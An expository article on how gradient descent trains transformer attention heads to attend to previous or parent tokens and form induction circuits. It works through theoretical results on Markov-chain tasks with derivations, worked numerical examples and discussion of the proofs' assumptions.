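# How gradient descent produces positional and parent-token attention in transformers

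## Attention, Markov chains and the circuit to be learned

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and gives a probability to each symbol that might come next. Almost all large language models are transformers. The central component is the attention head, which carries information from earlier positions in the sequence to the current one. Each head learns which earlier positions to use during training, when an algorithm called gradient descent changes the network's weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the prediction error.

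Some heads in trained transformers take nearly all of their information from a fixed distance back, most often from the symbol just before the current one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found such a head in the first layer of a small two-layer transformer, and found that heads in the second layer depended on it to continue repeated text. Theoretical work on how gradient descent produces these heads mostly uses small transformers and artificial data, because the right answer is then known in advance. Whoever designs the process that generates the data chooses which earlier symbol, called the parent token, each new symbol directly depends on. In the simplest process, the parent is always one place back. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, use a fixed graph to choose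 the parent of each position.

### What a head computes

The symbols are tokens. In a language model they are words, parts of words or characters; in the artificial tasks they are just letters from a small alphabet. The model holds one vector for every token in its vocabulary, the token embedding, and in the simplest design one vector for every position, the position embedding. The input at position $i$ is the sum $x_i = e_{s_i} + p_i$, where $s_i$ is the token standing there. A head then computes

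$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,V x_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(x_i^\top A\,x_j)}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp(x_i^\top A\,x_k)} .$$

$x_i^\top A x_j$ is the attention score of the pair $(i,j)$. In implementations, $A$ is written as the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. The fraction is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. It exaggerates differences, so a score that exceeds another by 5 gets about 148 times the weight. When $w_{ij}$ is large, position $i$ "attends to" position $j$, and the matrix $V$ determines what information the head takes from position $j$. The sums stop at $j=i$ because the causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens, which the model has to predict.

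The model adds $h_i$ to $x_i$ and passes the result to the next layer. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, where later layers read information that earlier layers write. Much of the theory uses a version that appends each head's output to the vector instead of adding it, so that the input and the outputs occupy separate coordinates. Nichani and colleagues prove that this "disentangled" transformer is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer. Much of the theory also omits the feed-forward layers that real transformers have between attention layers.

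Because the input is a sum, the score in the first layer splits into parts:

$$x_i^\top A x_j = \underbrace{p_i^\top A p_j}_{\text{position–position}} + \underbrace{e_{s_i}^\top A e_{s_j}}_{\text{token–token}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top A e_{s_j} + e_{s_i}^\top A p_j}_{\text{mixed}} .$$

Attention is positional if only the position–position part matters, so that the weights depend only on where tokens are, and semantic if only the token–token part matters, so that the weights depend only on what the tokens are. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) uses these terms. "Semantic" is slightly misleading, since it includes heads that only match identical letters.

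A fixed-offset head is a positional head whose score peaks a fixed number of positions back. When the offset is one, it is called a previous-token head, or copy head, and $p_i^\top A p_{i-1}$ must be large at every $i$. Some architectures, including the one in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026), make this easier by dropping position embeddings and adding a learned number $r_{i-j}$ to the score for each distance $i-j$. A single entry of $r$ then sets the offset for the whole sequence.

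The split is useful outside toy models too. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied a version of it to GPT-2. In deeper layers the vectors are no longer a simple sum of two embeddings, so they took the average vector at each position, over many texts, as the positional part and the remainder as content. Attention to neighbouring tokens came mainly from the position–position part, while attention to repeated tokens, and to the tokens following them, came from the content–content part. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, also found, from the weights alone, that the position terms in GPT-2's first layer favour close tokens, whatever those tokens are. However, GPT-2 rescales each input vector by a factor that depends on token and position together,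 so even its position–position term varies somewhat with the token.

### A chain that changes with every sequence

In a Markov chain, the distribution of the next token depends only on the current token. The transition matrix $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(s'\mid s)$ that $s'$ follows $s$. Most chains settle into long-run token frequencies $\mu$, called the stationary distribution, which another step of the chain leaves unchanged: $\mu(s')=\sum_s \mu(s)\,\pi(s'\mid s)$. For example, if a two-token chain moves from A to B with probability 0.2 and from B to A with probability 0.4, it spends two thirds of its time at A.

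If a single chain produced all the training data, a model could store $\pi$ in its weights and would need no attention at all. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, closed off that route by drawing a fresh transition matrix for every sequence, each row uniformly at random from all possible probability vectors. Their chains had mostly two or three states and started from the stationary distribution. The model now has to work out the transition probabilities from the sequence in front of it, without any change to its weights, which is an instance of in-context learning. Only one thing stays constant from sequence to sequence, namely that the parent sits one place back, and so that is what the weights can usefully store. (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, study a mixed case in which some token pairs are the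 same in all sequences and others are not, and analyse how weight matrices store them.)

Two ways of predicting from the sequence recur throughout the theory. The in-context unigram predictor uses token frequencies and ignores order:

$$\hat\mu(s')=\frac{|\{i: s_i=s'\}|}{T}.$$

The in-context bigram predictor uses only what has followed earlier occurrences of the current token $s_T$:

$$\hat\pi(s'\mid s_T)=\frac{|\{i: s_{i-1}=s_T,\ s_i=s'\}|}{|\{i: s_{i-1}=s_T\}|}.$$

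After the sequence A B C A C B A, the unigram predictor gives A a probability of 3/7 and B and C 2/7 each, even though A has never followed A. The bigram predictor counts only the tokens that followed the earlier As, which were B once and C once, so it gives B and C a probability of 1/2 each.

### The circuit, step by step

Two attention layers with one head each can compute the bigram predictor. The first layer is a previous-token head. Its position–position score is a large number $\beta_1$ for the pair $(i,i-1)$, and every other score is zero. Position 7 puts 96% of its weight on position 6 when $\beta_1=5$ and 99.97% when $\beta_1=10$. After this layer, each position's residual stream holds its own token and a copy of the previous one.

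The second layer is the induction head. It compares the final token, A, with the copied token at each position, giving a score of $\beta_2$ if they match and zero otherwise.

| Position | Token | Token copied from one place back | Match with final A | Second-layer weight, $\beta_2$ large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | excluded | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | yes | 1/2 |
| 3 | C | B | no | 0 |
| 4 | A | C | no | 0 |
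| 5 | C | A | yes | 1/2 |
| 6 | B | C | no | 0 |
| 7 | A | B | no | 0 |

The head matches on the token copied into each position but outputs the position's own token, so its output is half B and half C. Elhage and colleagues explain that matching against tokens shifted one place back makes the head attend to the token after an earlier A instead of to the A itself. Their trained induction heads worked even on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together could not have helped.

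Position 1 is a special case because no token precedes it. In the construction of Nichani and colleagues, it attends to itself, so it copies A and counts as a match. The output in this example would then be one third each for A, B and C. One such match has little effect in a long sequence. D'Angelo and colleagues exclude position 1 with a penalty in the second layer's positional scores, and the table does the same.

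Their formula also covers a match score that is not large. With positions 2 to 7 in play, the probability of B (and likewise of C) is

$$\frac{e^{\beta_2}+1}{2e^{\beta_2}+4},$$

and A gets the rest. At $\beta_2=0$ this is a third, the plain token frequency over those six positions. At $\beta_2=3$ it is 0.477, and as $\beta_2$ grows it approaches a half. One weight thus moves the model continuously from unigram to bigram prediction, provided the first layer already copies the previous token.

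### Why one layer falls short

The sequences A B C A C B A and A B A B C C A both contain three As, two Bs and two Cs, and both end in A, so a head that only counts frequencies gives the same output for both. But in the second sequence B has followed A each time, so the bigram predictor gives B a probability of one. More generally, each term in a single head's sum involves one earlier position $j$ and its token $s_j$. No term contains the pair $(s_{j-1},s_j)$, which the bigram predictor requires.

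Position embeddings give a single layer some access to order, so this comparison does not rule out one-layer models in general. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove a limit that holds even with position embeddings. Suppose Alice knows a string of $k$ bits and Bob wants the bit at a place known only to him. They build a sequence in which Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants, zeros at the other odd positions, and a second question mark at the end. A model that returns whatever followed the earlier question mark gives Bob his bit. In a one-layer model, each head's output is a ratio of sums over positions, and Alice can summarise her share of those sums in a message whose length does not grow with $k$ when the model's size is fixed. But a short message cannot hold enough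 information for Bob to recover any bit he might choose, so the number of heads times embedding dimension times bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. With two layers, a constant number of heads and dimensions is enough, with bits of precision logarithmic in the sequence length.

The task in the proof is to retrieve the most recent successor, whereas exact bigram prediction averages over all of them. The question mark has only one earlier occurrence in these sequences, so both tasks give the same answer and the bound also applies to exact bigram prediction. The bound does not rule out a one-layer model that does well on short sequences or on average. In an experiment by Bietti and colleagues, however, a two-layer transformer reached over 99% accuracy on tokens that the model could predict only from context, while a one-layer transformer reached around 55%.

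### Training, and four questions about it

That a circuit exists does not mean training will find it. Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The population loss is its average over the whole data distribution, as if training data were unlimited:

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(s_{T+1}\mid s_1,\dots,s_T)\big].$$

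Here $\theta$ stands for all trainable weights, and the average is over transition matrices, sequences and next tokens. If B follows in the worked example, the unigram predictor has a loss of 1.25 and the bigram predictor 0.69. If A follows, the bigram predictor's loss is infinite, which is why Nichani and colleagues add a small constant to the model's probabilities before taking the logarithm. Gradient descent repeats the update $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$ with a small step size $\eta$.

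Following these updates through a full transformer is too hard, so theorists study a reduced model, with most weights fixed or removed. Nichani and colleagues first trained two-layer disentangled transformers and saw that all but a few blocks of weights stayed small. They then kept just two trainable matrices: $A^{(1)}$, with a score for each pair of positions in the first layer, and $A^{(2)}$, with a score for each pair of tokens in the second. The first layer of this model cannot use token content, so a proof that it learns to attend to the parent shows how training selects a position, but not why training would favor position over content. Bietti and colleagues instead freeze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values and train the attention scores on vectors that contain both position and content.

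Results about such models address four questions. One is representation, meaning whether any setting of the weights computes the desired predictor. The hand-built circuit shows that one does for ordinary Markov chains. For chains in which the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are still enough, given feed-forward layers and normalisation between them.

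The exact bigram circuit does not minimise the loss for finite sequences. Edelman and colleagues show that when transition rows are drawn uniformly, the best estimate adds one to every transition count, up to a small correction for how the chain starts. In the worked example, this gives probabilities of 2/5 for B, 2/5 for C and 1/5 for A. A match score of $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ produces the same probabilities on this sequence, though not on others. The loss can also have several minima that correspond to different mechanisms. Cui and colleagues analyse an attention layer whose lowest minimum is positional under some conditions and semantic under others.

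Constructing a solution or describing the lowest minimum of the loss does not show whether gradient descent reaches a given solution from its starting weights. Each update depends only on the local slope of the loss, so training may end somewhere else.

Finally, even a solution that training can reach may require more data or time than is available. Cui and colleagues measure the data requirement by sample complexity, the number of training sequences divided by the embedding dimension. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) measure training time and find that, in their simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

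## How the gradient identifies a single parent token

Nichani and colleagues prove that when each position has at most one parent, gradient descent on a reduced two-layer transformer finds the parent of every position that has one. Early in training, the gradient of a first-layer attention score measures how closely the tokens at two positions follow the rule that links the last token to the next one. The parent and its child follow that rule exactly, so the parent's score grows fastest.

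### The task and the reduced model

All sequences share one hidden graph, which gives each position $i$ either a single earlier parent $p(i)$ or none. A position without a parent is a root. Each sequence then comes about in three steps:

1. Draw a transition matrix $\pi$, with stationary distribution $\mu$, from a fixed prior.
2. At each position before the last, draw $s_i$ from $\mu$ if $i$ is a root, and from $\pi(\cdot\mid s_{p(i)})$ otherwise.
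3. Draw the last token $s_T$ uniformly from the $S$ tokens of the alphabet, and the target $s_{T+1}$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid s_T)$.

When each position has at most one parent, the graph is a collection of trees. Setting $p(i)=i-1$ gives an ordinary Markov chain. If each odd position is instead a root and the parent of the next even position, the sequence resembles a prompt of input-output pairs from an unknown function. Positions can also share a parent. For any of these graphs, replacing $s_{i-1}$ with $s_{p(i)}$ in the in-context bigram predictor gives a good prediction, because the predictor then counts the tokens whose parent equals $s_T$.

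The disentangled transformer represents each input as a one-hot vector for the token followed by a one-hot vector for the position. With 10 tokens and 20 positions, the combined vector has 30 coordinates. Each layer doubles that number by appending its output, so the first attention matrix has 900 entries and the second has 3,600. The two-layer circuit needs only one block of each matrix. In the first, the position–position block $A^{(1)}$ is a large multiple of the graph's adjacency matrix, so each position copies its parent's token. In the second, the token–token block $A^{(2)}$ is a large multiple of the identity matrix.

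A root has no large score in its row, so it attends equally to all positions up to its own and copies their average. Its match score is then roughly $\beta_2\mu(s_T)$, compared with $\beta_2$ for a true match. With $\beta_2=5$ and $\mu(s_T)=0.1$, a true match gets an unnormalised weight of 148 and a root gets 1.6, so roots have little influence once $\beta_2$ is large.

The reduced model fixes every other block at its value in this circuit. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the one-hot token vectors, and $x_T$ the vector of the last token, the model is

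$$f_\theta = X^\top\,\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(A^{(1)}\big)\,X\,A^{(2)\top}x_T\Big).$$

The inner softmax produces the first-layer weights $w_{ij}$. It works on each row separately, and the causal mask limits it to positions up to $i$. With 20 positions and 10 tokens, 310 numbers remain to train.

Training starts from $A^{(1)}=0$, which gives uniform attention, and $A^{(2)}=\beta_0 I$ with a very small $\beta_0$. Stage one trains only $A^{(1)}$ by gradient descent, and stage two trains only $A^{(2)}$. If $\beta_0$ were zero, the second layer's output would not depend on what the first layer copies, so $A^{(1)}$ would have no gradient.

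### The gradient of the first layer

Write $x_{i,s}=1$ if position $i$ holds token $s$, and 0 otherwise. With $\beta_0$ close to zero the second layer attends almost uniformly, and a first-order expansion of the outer softmax gives the predicted probability of $s'$ when the last token is $s$:

$$f_\theta(s'\mid s)\approx\hat\mu(s')+\frac{\beta_0}{T}\sum_i\big(x_{i,s'}-\hat\mu(s')\big)\sum_{j\le i}w_{ij}\,x_{j,s}.$$

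The model thus starts as the in-context unigram predictor $\hat\mu$. The correction raises the probability of $s'$ if positions holding $s'$ attend to $s$ more than other positions do.

The last token is uniform, so the loss is the average of $-\sum_{s'}\pi(s'\mid s)\log f_\theta(s'\mid s)$ over all $S$ values of $s$. Since $\log(\hat\mu+\delta)\approx\log\hat\mu+\delta/\hat\mu$ for small $\delta$, and $\hat\mu\approx\mu$ in a long sequence, the loss becomes

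$$L\approx L_{\text{unigram}}-\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\sum_i\sum_{j\le i}w_{ij}\,g_{ij},$$

$$g_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}\,P(s_j=s,\ s_i=s')\Big]-1 .$$

The ratio $\pi(s'\mid s)/\mu(s')$ is the factor by which $s'$ is more common after $s$ than overall. It enters through the loss, because the model should predict $\pi$ but so far predicts $\mu$. $g_{ij}$ averages this factor over the tokens that occur at positions $j$ and $i$, so $g_{ij}$ is large when those tokens are related like a last token and its successor.

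Differentiating through the inner softmax gives the update for a single score:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial A^{(1)}_{ij}}\approx\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\,w_{ij}\Big(g_{ij}-\sum_{k\le i}w_{ik}\,g_{ik}\Big).$$

A score rises if its $g_{ij}$ exceeds the current weighted average of its row, and falls otherwise. In matrix form, this multiplies $g_i$ by the softmax Jacobian, $\mathrm{diag}(w_i)-w_iw_i^\top$. Nichani and colleagues derive this formula by the same expansion and then bound its error, which shrinks like one over the square root of an effective sequence length.

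### Why no other position scores higher

At the parent, the joint probability is $P(s_{p(i)}=s,\ s_i=s')=\mu(s)\,\pi(s'\mid s)$. Substituting it gives

$$g_{i,p(i)}=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s'\mid s)^2}{\mu(s')}-1\Big].$$

This is the chi-squared mutual information between parent and child, given the transition matrix. In general, the chi-squared mutual information of two variables is

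$$I_{\chi^2}(Y;Z)=\sum_{y,z}\frac{P(y,z)^2}{P(y)P(z)}-1,$$

and it is zero when they are independent.

At any other position, $g_{ij}$ is not a mutual information, but it has a close relation to two of them. For a fixed $\pi$, and with $P_{ij}(s,s')$ for the joint probability, it can be rewritten as

$$g_{ij}(\pi)=\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\big[\mu(s)\pi(s'\mid s)-\mu(s)\mu(s')\big]\big[P_{ij}(s,s')-\mu(s)\mu(s')\big]}{\mu(s)\,\mu(s')} .$$

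The first bracket measures how far a parent and child are from independence, and the second does the same for positions $j$ and $i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the geometric mean of the two mutual informations, and therefore at most their ordinary average:

$$g_{ij}(\pi)\le\tfrac12\,I_{\chi^2}(s_i;s_{p(i)})+\tfrac12\,I_{\chi^2}(s_i;s_j).$$

We still need to show that the second term is smaller than the first. Given $\pi$ and the parent's token, $s_i$ is independent of every other earlier token, so $s_j$ carries information about $s_i$ only through the parent. By the data processing inequality, such an intermediate random step cannot increase mutual information. Hence $I_{\chi^2}(s_i;s_j)\le I_{\chi^2}(s_i;s_{p(i)})$, and the parent has the highest score.

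The actual gradient differs slightly from $g$, so gradient descent needs the parent to lead every other position by a definite margin. Nichani and colleagues therefore assume that every transition probability exceeds $\gamma/S$ for some $\gamma>0$, and that the rows of $\pi$ differ from $\mu$ by a minimum amount. Under these assumptions, each further edge between $i$ and $j$ multiplies the mutual information by at most $1-\gamma$, and the parent's lead is at least $\gamma^3/2S$.

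This argument fails for $j=i$, which the causal mask allows. A token depends on itself more strongly than on its parent, so the inequality gives no useful bound. A direct calculation gives $g_{ii}=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_s\pi(s\mid s)\big]-1$, which is zero if a token follows itself with average probability $1/S$. Nichani and colleagues assume this by requiring every entry of $\pi$ to average $1/S$ over the prior. They also require relabelling the tokens to leave the prior unchanged.

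For a root, every entry of $g_i$ is zero, because its token is independent of all earlier ones given $\pi$. Its row barely moves, so its attention stays near uniform. The proof bounds this movement only loosely for roots near the start of the sequence, but there are too few of these roots to affect the prediction much.

Picking the most informative earlier position for each token is a known way to recover a tree. The Chow–Liu algorithm of 1968 weights every pair of variables by its mutual information and keeps the tree with the largest total weight. If the order of the variables is known, this reduces to choosing the predecessor with the highest mutual information for each variable. Gradient descent selects the same predecessor without computing the mutual information of the other pairs.

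Chow and Liu used the standard, logarithmic mutual information. The chi-squared version here comes from linearising the next-token loss around the token frequencies. In *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead train attention directly on an information measure they designed, which also handles several parents. They suggest that chi-squared may not be the most effective choice.

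### A chain with two states

In a two-token example, a Markov chain switches from one token to the other with probability 0.2 in half of the sequences and 0.8 in the rest. Both tokens have a long-run frequency of ½, and every entry of $\pi$ averages ½ over the prior. Each chain is described by $\lambda=1-2\times(\text{switching probability})$, which is $0.6$ or $-0.6$. Tokens $d$ places apart are equal with probability $(1+\lambda^d)/2$, and putting this into the formula gives $g=\lambda^{d+1}$. At lag 1 with $\lambda=0.6$, the sum is $2(0.8^2+0.2^2)-1=0.36$.

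| Lag | $g$ if $\lambda=0.6$ | $g$ if $\lambda=-0.6$ | Mean signal | Chi-squared mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (itself) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (parent) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The signals at lags 0 and 2 cancel because they have opposite signs in the two kinds of chain. The remaining alternative to the parent is lag 3, whose signal is 0.23 lower than the parent's. The guaranteed gap is much smaller, at $\gamma^3/(2S)=0.016$ for $\gamma=0.4$.

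Position 4 starts with a weight of ¼ on each of positions 1 to 4. Their signals are 0.13, 0, 0.36 and 0, with a weighted average of 0.122. Subtracting this average from each signal and multiplying by ¼ gives the change in each score, in units of $\eta_1\beta_0/ST$, where $\eta_1$ is the step size.

| Position attended to | Lag | First update | Weight after a step of 20 units | Next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
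| 1 | 3 | +0.002 | 0.19 | −0.022 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.031 | 0.10 | −0.024 |
| 3 (parent) | 1 | +0.059 | 0.61 | +0.071 |
| 4 (itself) | 0 | −0.031 | 0.10 | −0.024 |

The score at lag 3 rises slightly at first, but once the parent holds most of the weight, the row's average rises to 0.24 and the score at lag 3 falls like the others. Later positions learn more slowly because their initial weights are smaller. At position 20, the parent's first update is only 0.017. For stage one to reach every position, the proof allows a total training time (steps times step size) of order $T^2\log T/\beta_0$. Since $\beta_0$ must be no larger than about $T^{-3/2}$ for a chain, this is at least $T^{3.5}\log T$.

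The example also shows why the mutual information has to be conditional on $\pi$. If all the sequences were pooled, neighbouring tokens would be equal exactly half the time and would look independent, while tokens two apart would be equal 68% of the time. Chow and Liu's method would then not link any position to its parent. The gradient avoids this error because the target comes from the same chain as the rest of the sequence.

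The theorem's result also depends on the constant-mean assumption. It tolerates some violation, but a prior dominated by chains that tend to repeat themselves would reverse the result. Suppose a share $q$ of the sequences came from the chain that switches with probability 0.2. The signal for self-attention would then be $0.6(2q-1)$, while the parent's would stay at 0.36. Above $q=0.8$, self-attention would have the larger signal, and stage one would converge to a head that copies the current token.

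### Stage two and the theorem

With the parent weights in place, stage two has only one effective parameter. The symmetry of the prior keeps $A^{(2)}$ equal to $\beta I$ plus a constant in every entry, and the constant cancels in the softmax. For a long sequence with hardly any roots, the model's prediction is a mixture,

$$f_\theta(s'\mid s)\approx\rho\,\pi(s'\mid s)+(1-\rho)\,\mu(s'),\qquad \rho=\frac{(e^\beta-1)\,\mu(s)}{1+(e^\beta-1)\,\mu(s)} .$$

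In the two-state example, $\rho$ is 0 at $\beta=0$, 0.46 at $\beta=1$ and 0.91 at $\beta=3$. The loss at these values is 0.693, 0.562 and 0.503, and its minimum is 0.500. Most of the improvement comes before the second layer's attention is sharp.

Nichani and colleagues show that the gradient keeps pushing $\beta$ upwards. To a good approximation, the gradient's size is again a measure of dependence between the current token and the next, so it is positive whenever the two are dependent. But their lower bound on the gradient shrinks like $e^{-2\beta}$. They follow $\beta$ only until $e^\beta$ is about $T_{\text{eff}}^{1/12}$, where $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sequence length, because beyond that the proof's error terms could exceed the bound.

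The theorem applies when $T_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds some polynomial in $S$ and $1/\gamma$, and when at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the positions have a parent. For suitable step sizes and numbers of steps, the trained model satisfies

$$L(\hat\theta)-L^*\lesssim\frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}},\qquad w_{i,p(i)}\ge 1-O(1/T)\ \text{ for every } i \text{ that has a parent}.$$

$L^*$ is the loss of a predictor that knows $\pi$, and $c$ is a constant. The bound proves that the excess loss vanishes as sequences grow, but it is almost useless for estimating how fast. The exponent in the last line of the proof is $\gamma/24$, which is 1/60 in the two-state example. Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound would require a sequence $2^{60}$ times longer. The mixture formula suggests that the excess loss actually falls far faster.

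The effective length is $T$ divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) in any one tree. A chain has one leaf, as does each input–output pair, so both graphs have $T_{\text{eff}}=T$. If nearly all positions are children of position 1, $T_{\text{eff}}$ is close to one, regardless of the sequence's length. Such a sequence shows only what follows a single token, so it contains no evidence about the other rows of $\pi$.

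Counting leaves gives only a crude measure of effective length for trees that branch steadily. A balanced binary tree has about $T/2$ leaves, so its effective length is about 2. The appendix to the proof gives a finer definition, $T^2/\sum_{i,j}\lambda^{d(i,j)}$, where $d(i,j)$ is the number of edges between two positions and $\lambda$ limits how much correlation survives each edge. With $\lambda=0.6$, this length grows in proportion to $T$ for the binary tree.

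A second theorem covers chains that the prior would rarely or never produce. If all transition probabilities of a new chain are at least $\gamma/S$, then with probability 0.99 over the sequence, the trained model's predictions match the true probabilities up to the same kind of error. Given a long enough sequence, a model trained on the two symmetric chains above would also predict a chain that moves from A to B with probability 0.3 and from B to A with probability 0.6. A network that had memorised the two training chains and only identified which one produced the sequence would fail here. But the reduced model cannot store a transition matrix, so part of this generalisation follows from the choice of which parameters to freeze.

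### What trained networks learned

Nichani and colleagues also trained complete disentangled transformers, with one head per layer and every block trainable. They used a vocabulary of 10 tokens, sequences of length 20, batches of 1,024 and $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) steps of gradient descent. The main text gives the initial learning rate as 1, but the appendix gives 0.3. They drew each row of $\pi$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which tends to produce very uneven rows. The squared probabilities in a row sum to 0.55 on average, compared with 0.1 for a uniform row, so parent and child are strongly dependent and the signal is large.

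On a Markov chain, input–output pairs and a random graph, the first layer's position–position block converged to the graph's adjacency matrix. The relevant blocks of the second layer and of the output matrix converged to the identity, and all other entries stayed small.

A further test used 20 random graphs on 20 positions, with an alphabet of three. Each position was a root with probability ½, and otherwise had a parent drawn uniformly from the earlier positions. The average attention to the parent was 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs. Uniform attention would have given about 0.14. The heads attended mostly to the parents, though the average was below the theorem's limit of one.

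The first layer's average attention still approximately matched the adjacency matrix in a more standard transformer, which had a feed-forward layer between the attention layers and fixed random 30-dimensional embeddings. Random embeddings overlap, so positions and tokens no longer had separate coordinates. But on the random graph, roots attended to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly. In the circuit described above, every root would then count as a match whenever the last token equals the first, which would shift the prediction towards plain token frequencies.

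### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem does not explain why the first layer uses position at all. The evidence on that point comes from experiments with all blocks free, run on small networks and the same task. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) adds some support from a related task, where the distance to the parent changes from sequence to sequence. In trained three-layer transformers, both standard and disentangled, the attention maps of the first and third layers were nearly identical to those of a hand-built solution, while the second layer differed slightly. But the first-layer attention in that solution depends on transition probabilities, not on a fixed parent position. The result therefore shows that training can find a sparse theoretical construction, but it is not direct evidence of how a head finds its parent.

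Training the layers in turn seems to be mainly a convenience for the proof. The approximate loss contains $\beta_0$ multiplied by $\sum w_{ij}g_{ij}$, so each factor scales the gradient of the other. In the two-state chain, uniform attention already gives a positive sum. If both layers trained together, $\beta$ would start to grow by itself and would then speed up the first layer. (This mutual dependence also matters for the plateau that often precedes the circuit.)

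In the experiments with the full disentangled transformer, all matrices started at zero and trained together. Only the output matrix can have a gradient at the first step, since nothing else affects the prediction yet, so the attention matrices start learning later. The circuit still formed, even though this start differs from the one in the theorem. Muşat and colleagues also used standard training for a two-layer attention-only transformer, on a task of labelling an item from earlier item–label pairs, and its first layer learned to attend to the previous token through position embeddings. The gradient analysis in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, which uses relative positions, keeps the two stages, so it adds no evidence about training all the matrices together.

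The assumption of unlimited data seems to matter little for finding parents. Nichani and colleagues sketch an extension to $N$ training sequences, where the estimated signals have error at most of order $\log T/\sqrt N$. The parent's lead does not shrink with $T$, so by this bound $N$ would need to grow only like $(\log T)^2$ for the parents to stand out. They state a much larger requirement, about $T_{\text{eff}}\log T$ sequences, because they also want the rows of the roots to stay nearly uniform.

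The sketch is easier than ordinary training in two ways. Noise breaks the symmetry that reduced stage two to one parameter, so the authors replace that stage with a single large gradient step on fresh data. Their finite-data loss also uses the whole distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid s_T)$ as the target, whereas a language model is trained on just one next token, so its gradient is noisier. The experiments processed 134 million sequences per run, which is close to the unlimited-data case.

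Drawing the last token uniformly is less natural, since in ordinary text the last token simply continues the sequence. The uniform draw gives every row of $\pi$ the same weight in the loss, and this is what makes the parent's signal an exact mutual information. If the last token came from $\mu$ instead, the parent's signal would be

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_s\mu(s)^2\,\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\mu\big)\Big],\qquad \chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}-1,$$

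with $\mu(s)^2$ where the mutual information has $\mu(s)$. In a Markov chain the parent still beats all earlier positions, because the data processing inequality holds separately for each $s$. The signal for self-attention no longer cancels exactly, though, and for positions that share a parent the proof would need a new argument. Nothing changes in the two-state example, where both tokens are equally frequent. The paper's single-parent experiments all use the uniform draw, and so leave this assumption untested. Its experiments with several parents do not use it, and the heads there still found the parents, but the theorem does not cover that task.

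The proof needs long sequences because it replaces the token frequencies of each sequence with $\mu$. This causes an error of order $T_{\text{eff}}^{-1/2}$ in the signals, which at $T=20$ is 0.22 before any constants, about the same as the parent's lead in the two-state example. Sequences of 20 tokens from an alphabet of 10 are therefore well outside the range the theorem covers. The Dirichlet prior with parameter 0.1 is also well outside it, because the smallest of the hundred transition probabilities is typically around $10^{-20}$, which makes $\gamma$ practically zero. The networks still recovered the graph under these conditions, which suggests that the mechanism works under much broader conditions than the proof covers. Bietti and colleagues study the opposite regime, where the alphabet is much larger than the context, and need a different argument.

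## From separate positions to one shared offset

In the proof by Nichani and colleagues, the first-layer matrix has a separate score for every pair of positions. A Markov chain requires far fewer scores, because each token's parent is always the token just before it. The position encoding, which gives attention information about positions, affects both what the first layer can store and how fast it learns.

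### One score per pair or one per distance

For sequences of length 20, the causal mask leaves 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 entries in a table of position scores. A relative bias sets $A^{(1)}_{ij}=r_{i-j}$, which takes 20 parameters, one for each offset from 0 to 19. Because the bias applies the same offsets at every position, it can't store an arbitrary tree as the table can.

Each $r_m$ fills one diagonal of the table. By the chain rule, its gradient is the sum of the table's gradients along that diagonal:

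$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_m}=\sum_{i=m+1}^{T}\frac{\partial L}{\partial A^{(1)}_{i,i-m}} .$$

In a stationary chain the signal $g_{ij}$ depends only on the distance, so we can write it as $g_m$ for offset $m$. The update rule for the table then gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_m}\approx\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\sum_{i=m+1}^{T}w_{i,i-m}\,\big(g_m-\bar g_i\big),$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the weighted average of the signals in row $i$.

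The bias for the parent's offset, $r_1$, becomes the largest at the first step and stays the largest. By the mutual-information argument, the parent's offset has the largest signal, $g_1$, so in every row its bracket is positive and larger than any other. All biases start at zero, and as long as none exceeds $r_1$, no offset has more weight than offset one in any row. So $r_1$ gets the largest update and remains the largest bias, and the same argument applies at the next step.

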